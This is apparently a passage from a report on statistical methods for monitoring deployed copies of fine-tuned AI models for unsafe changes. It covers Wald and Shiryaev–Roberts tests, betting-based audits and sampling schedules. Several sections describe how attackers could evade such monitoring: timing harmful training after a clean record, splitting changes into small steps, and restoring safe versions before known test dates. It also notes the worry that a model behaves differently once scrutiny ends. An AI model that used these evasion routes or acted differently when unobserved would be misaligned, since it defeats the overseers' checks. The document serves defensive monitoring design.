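In 1945 Abraham Wald published a test that allows a check after every observation. It compares two possible prevalences, a good one *p₀* and a bad one *p₁*. After *n* tests that find *x* unsafe copies, the provider calculates how much more likely that result would be under the bad prevalence:

ratio = (p₁/p₀)ˣ × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ⁻ˣ

For error rates of about 5% each way, the procedure rejects if the ratio reaches 19, accepts if it falls to 1/19, and otherwise tests another copy.

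For the earlier batch of 200,000 copies, if the good prevalence is 0.01% and the bad one is 0.1%, each unsafe copy multiplies the ratio by ten and each safe copy lowers it by 0.09%. The provider accepts the batch after 3,270 tests if all the tested copies are safe, and each unsafe copy it finds raises that number by about 2,560. It rejects the batch if it finds two unsafe copies within the first 1,844 tests.

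At a prevalence of 0.01%, this plan takes about 4,200 tests on average and wrongly rejects the batch 2.4% of the time. At 0.1%, it takes about 2,500 tests on average and wrongly accepts the batch 5% of the time. The single-sample plan with similar protection always takes 6,294 tests, and the two-stage plan takes about 4,500 on average. But with this plan, the provider cannot know in advance when testing will end.

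### Bets that stay valid whenever testing stops

Wald's ratio is also the wealth of a gambler like the one described earlier, but this one bets that the fleet is bad. As before, the provider can stop when the original $1 reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of rejecting a good fleet. Statisticians call such tests *anytime-valid*. A *confidence sequence* is a series of bounds with the same property. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), these sequences stay valid under continuous monitoring, unlike traditional tests with a fixed sample size.

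An anytime-valid test can still be slow to detect a change. Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and bets that daily finds have doubled from 10 to 20. If the finds vary randomly around their average, a day with *x* finds multiplies the gambler's money by 2ˣ × e⁻¹⁰. An ordinary day with ten finds leaves less than 5% of the money, and ten such days leave less than a trillionth of a dollar. If finds then doubled, the gambler would need about eight days to win back the dollar.

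The *Shiryaev–Roberts procedure*, developed in the 1960s, avoids this by starting a new gambler with $1 every day and adding up all their money. If yesterday's total was *M*, today's is

(1 + M) × 2ˣ × e⁻¹⁰

If the provider raises the alarm when the total reaches $1,000, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1,000 days. After a real doubling, two days in a row with 20 finds each would trigger the alarm.

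This example assumes the provider knows what to count. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to text and images, where almost anything could change. In one version, a language model uses past items to generate yes-or-no questions that might separate newer items from older ones. The gambler then bets on the answers for the next item. The false-alarm guarantee is approximate because the method estimates normal behavior from a small reference set, but 30 reference items were enough in the paper's experiments.

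They tried it on notes that an AI system drafted for doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, in the 60 days before and after a known model update. Methods that learned what to measure detected the update sooner than methods with a fixed measure. Answers to the questions showed that doctors restructured the drafts and deleted unnecessary material less often after the update, so it had probably made the notes better. A provider using such a monitor would still have to find out whether a change was harmful.

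### Checking whether one copy has changed

A provider can also use betting to compare a copy with the version that last passed a full test. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, give the same prompts to an old and a new version of a model and score each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, trained only on earlier prompts, tries to tell the two versions apart by their scores. If the scores are *b* and *b′* and the network's outputs for them are φ(*b*) and φ(*b′*), the prompt multiplies the gambler's money by

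[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε

The tolerance ε is the amount of change the tester is willing to ignore. The test reports a change larger than ε if the original $1 grows to $20.

Researchers removed the safety training from three models with seven or eight billion weights by training adapters on unsafe answers, and saved ten versions of each model during training. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least-changed versions almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts to detect versions that had changed more.

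When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false positive rate stayed below 5%. For two of the three models, an ordinary test repeated after every batch gave false alarms in 8.3% of runs, which is only two of the 24 runs per model. Li's results are therefore much stronger evidence of the danger of repeated testing.

Richter and colleagues also trained five versions of Llama 3 on ordinary tasks, and all five became more toxic. The worst, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. The test detected all five versions every time when its tolerance was just large enough to ignore a change in the sampling settings.

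Running this test on 10,000 copies a day at the 5% level could produce up to 500 false alarms. Raising the threshold from $20 to $10,000 would reduce that to at most one a day on average. Reaching the higher threshold would take only about three times as many prompts, because a winning gambler's money grows exponentially. But Richter and colleagues warn that the test is not designed to detect backdoors.

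### Choosing the next test from the last result

After finding an unsafe copy, an inspector may want to test others trained with the same recipe. The formulas for random samples do not allow this, but betting tests can. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues study an auditor looking for a weak group, which makes up at least 5% of a system's inputs and on which the system's average score is below a set limit.

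The first of two gamblers bets against the hypothesis that no weak group exists. If this gambler reaches $20, the system fails. The second bets against the hypothesis that the auditor's strategy will settle on a weak group within *m* tests. If this gambler reaches $20, the system passes this particular audit. The auditor can fail a system at any time, but cannot reliably pass it before test *m*, because a weak group might still turn up.

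In one experiment, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues used 448 science questions and simulated a system that was weak in chemistry. The passing threshold was 85% correct answers, and each audit could use up to 250 questions. An auditor who already knew the weak group needed as few as 15 to 25 questions. Auditors who followed a plan fixed in advance often passed a system that had a weak group, so a pass means little if the auditor's strategy is poor.

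They also audited an AI system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human reviewers on 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The auditor was not given the categories, but it learned to sample the least accurate ones most often.

For a fleet, this approach is suited to finding a faulty recipe or base model. It would not help find 1,000 unsafe copies scattered among 10 million. Even if all 1,000 were in one group of 500,000 copies, the smallest group this definition allows, 99.8% of that group would be safe.

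### Testing less after a clean record

Dodge, who had designed batch plans with Romig, published a plan for continuous production in 1943. NAPPO's *Risk Based Sampling*, a manual from the North American Plant Protection Organization, gives the steps:

1. Inspect every item until *i* in a row have no defect.
2. Then inspect only a random fraction *f* of the items.
3. After finding a defect, go back to inspecting every item.

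A provider could treat each copy's latest update as an item and apply the plan separately to each training recipe. If a fraction *p* of updates make a copy unsafe, full inspection lasts for an average of

u = [1 − (1 − p)ⁱ] / [p(1 − p)ⁱ]

updates, and sampling lasts for *v* = 1/(*fp*). The average share of updates that the provider tests is therefore (*u* + *fv*)/(*u* + *v*). The table uses *i* = 3,000 and *f* = 1%, and assumes a perfect test and the repair of every unsafe copy found.

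| Updates that make a copy unsafe | Updates tested | Unsafe updates after testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.3% | 0.0099% |
| 0.1% | 17% | 0.083% |
| 0.2% | 80% | 0.039% |
| 1% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% |

Testing increases automatically when a recipe gets worse. As long as the failure rate stays constant, whatever it is, no more than about 0.088% of updates would remain unsafe in the long run.

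Under the original plan, inspectors return to full inspection after a single defect. In a later version, they keep sampling after the first defect and return to full inspection only if they find another among the next *k* items sampled. A third version adds an immediate check of the next four items, to protect against a sudden fall in quality.

Border inspectors use these plans to reward importers with good records. In Australia, they inspect 10% to 50% of a qualifying importer's consignments, and go back to inspecting all of them after a failure. According to NAPPO, a 2013 analysis in Mexico found that the third version cut inspection costs by about half for importers who had gone at least three years without a quarantine pest.

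Most of these plans assume that the quality of one item is unrelated to that of the next, which is unlikely to hold when someone is planning an attack. If the provider applied the plan to each user separately, an attacker could build up a clean record with harmless updates, then train the harmful behavior once tests had become rare. A good record should therefore never reduce the chance of a test below the rate needed to deter attackers.

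### Retesting after large updates

The provider could also retest a copy whenever its weights change a lot. Suppose large updates trigger 10,000 extra tests a day, on top of the 10,000 random ones. If the test is perfect and 60% of new failures come with a large update, the provider catches six of the ten daily failures immediately. The other four wait an average of 1,000 days, so about 4,000 copies are unsafe at any time. Spending the extra tests on random copies would leave about 5,000. Testing after large updates is better than adding random tests whenever more than half of new failures come with a large update.

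If the test has a sensitivity of 56.2%, triggered testing has to cover about 89%, because an unsafe copy that wrongly passes the triggered test goes back to waiting for a random test.

Small updates may be the dangerous ones. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the weights changed quickly at first, and the safety score collapsed after the changes had slowed. A retest trigger based only on the size of the latest update could miss such a failure, and an attacker could evade it by dividing a harmful change into many small steps. Measuring the total change since the copy last passed a test would make both harder to miss. The provider would still have to learn from its own failures how much change is dangerous.

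### Random or fixed retest dates

Suppose the provider tests every copy in a fixed order, 10,000 a day, and starts again after 1,000 days. A copy that becomes unsafe by accident then waits an average of 500 days for its next test, half as long as with random retesting. Random retesting takes longer because it tests some copies again soon after their last test and leaves others untested for years.

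If copies are tested on fixed dates, an attacker who knows the dates can restore a safe version just before each test and bring back the unsafe one afterward. The table compares three ways to use 10,000 perfect tests a day. The last column assumes that the attacker knows the fixed dates but cannot predict the random ones.

| Plan | Average wait to find an accidental failure | Chance of catching the attacker within a year |
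|---|---|---|
| All tests in a fixed order | 500 days | 0% |
| Half in a fixed order, half random | 736 days | 17% |
| All tests random | 1,000 days | 31% |

Another option is to test each copy once per 1,000-day cycle, on a secret random date. The average time from an accidental failure to the next test is then about 583 days. But an attacker who notices the test knows that the copy won't be tested again until the next cycle begins, so the provider should add some fully random tests.

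Tests should also be hard to notice. The first version of Richter and colleagues' paper, from 2024, gives the example of a government that fears a model will behave differently once official scrutiny ends. The regulator poses as an ordinary customer and compares the model's new answers with those from the original certification. A provider can hide a test more easily by saving a copy at a secret, random time and examining it later.

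Secrecy does little to help catch a brief attack. If a copy is unsafe for only one day, 10,000 random tests have a 0.1% chance of catching it. To improve those odds, the provider would have to save far more versions or test updates before they take effect.
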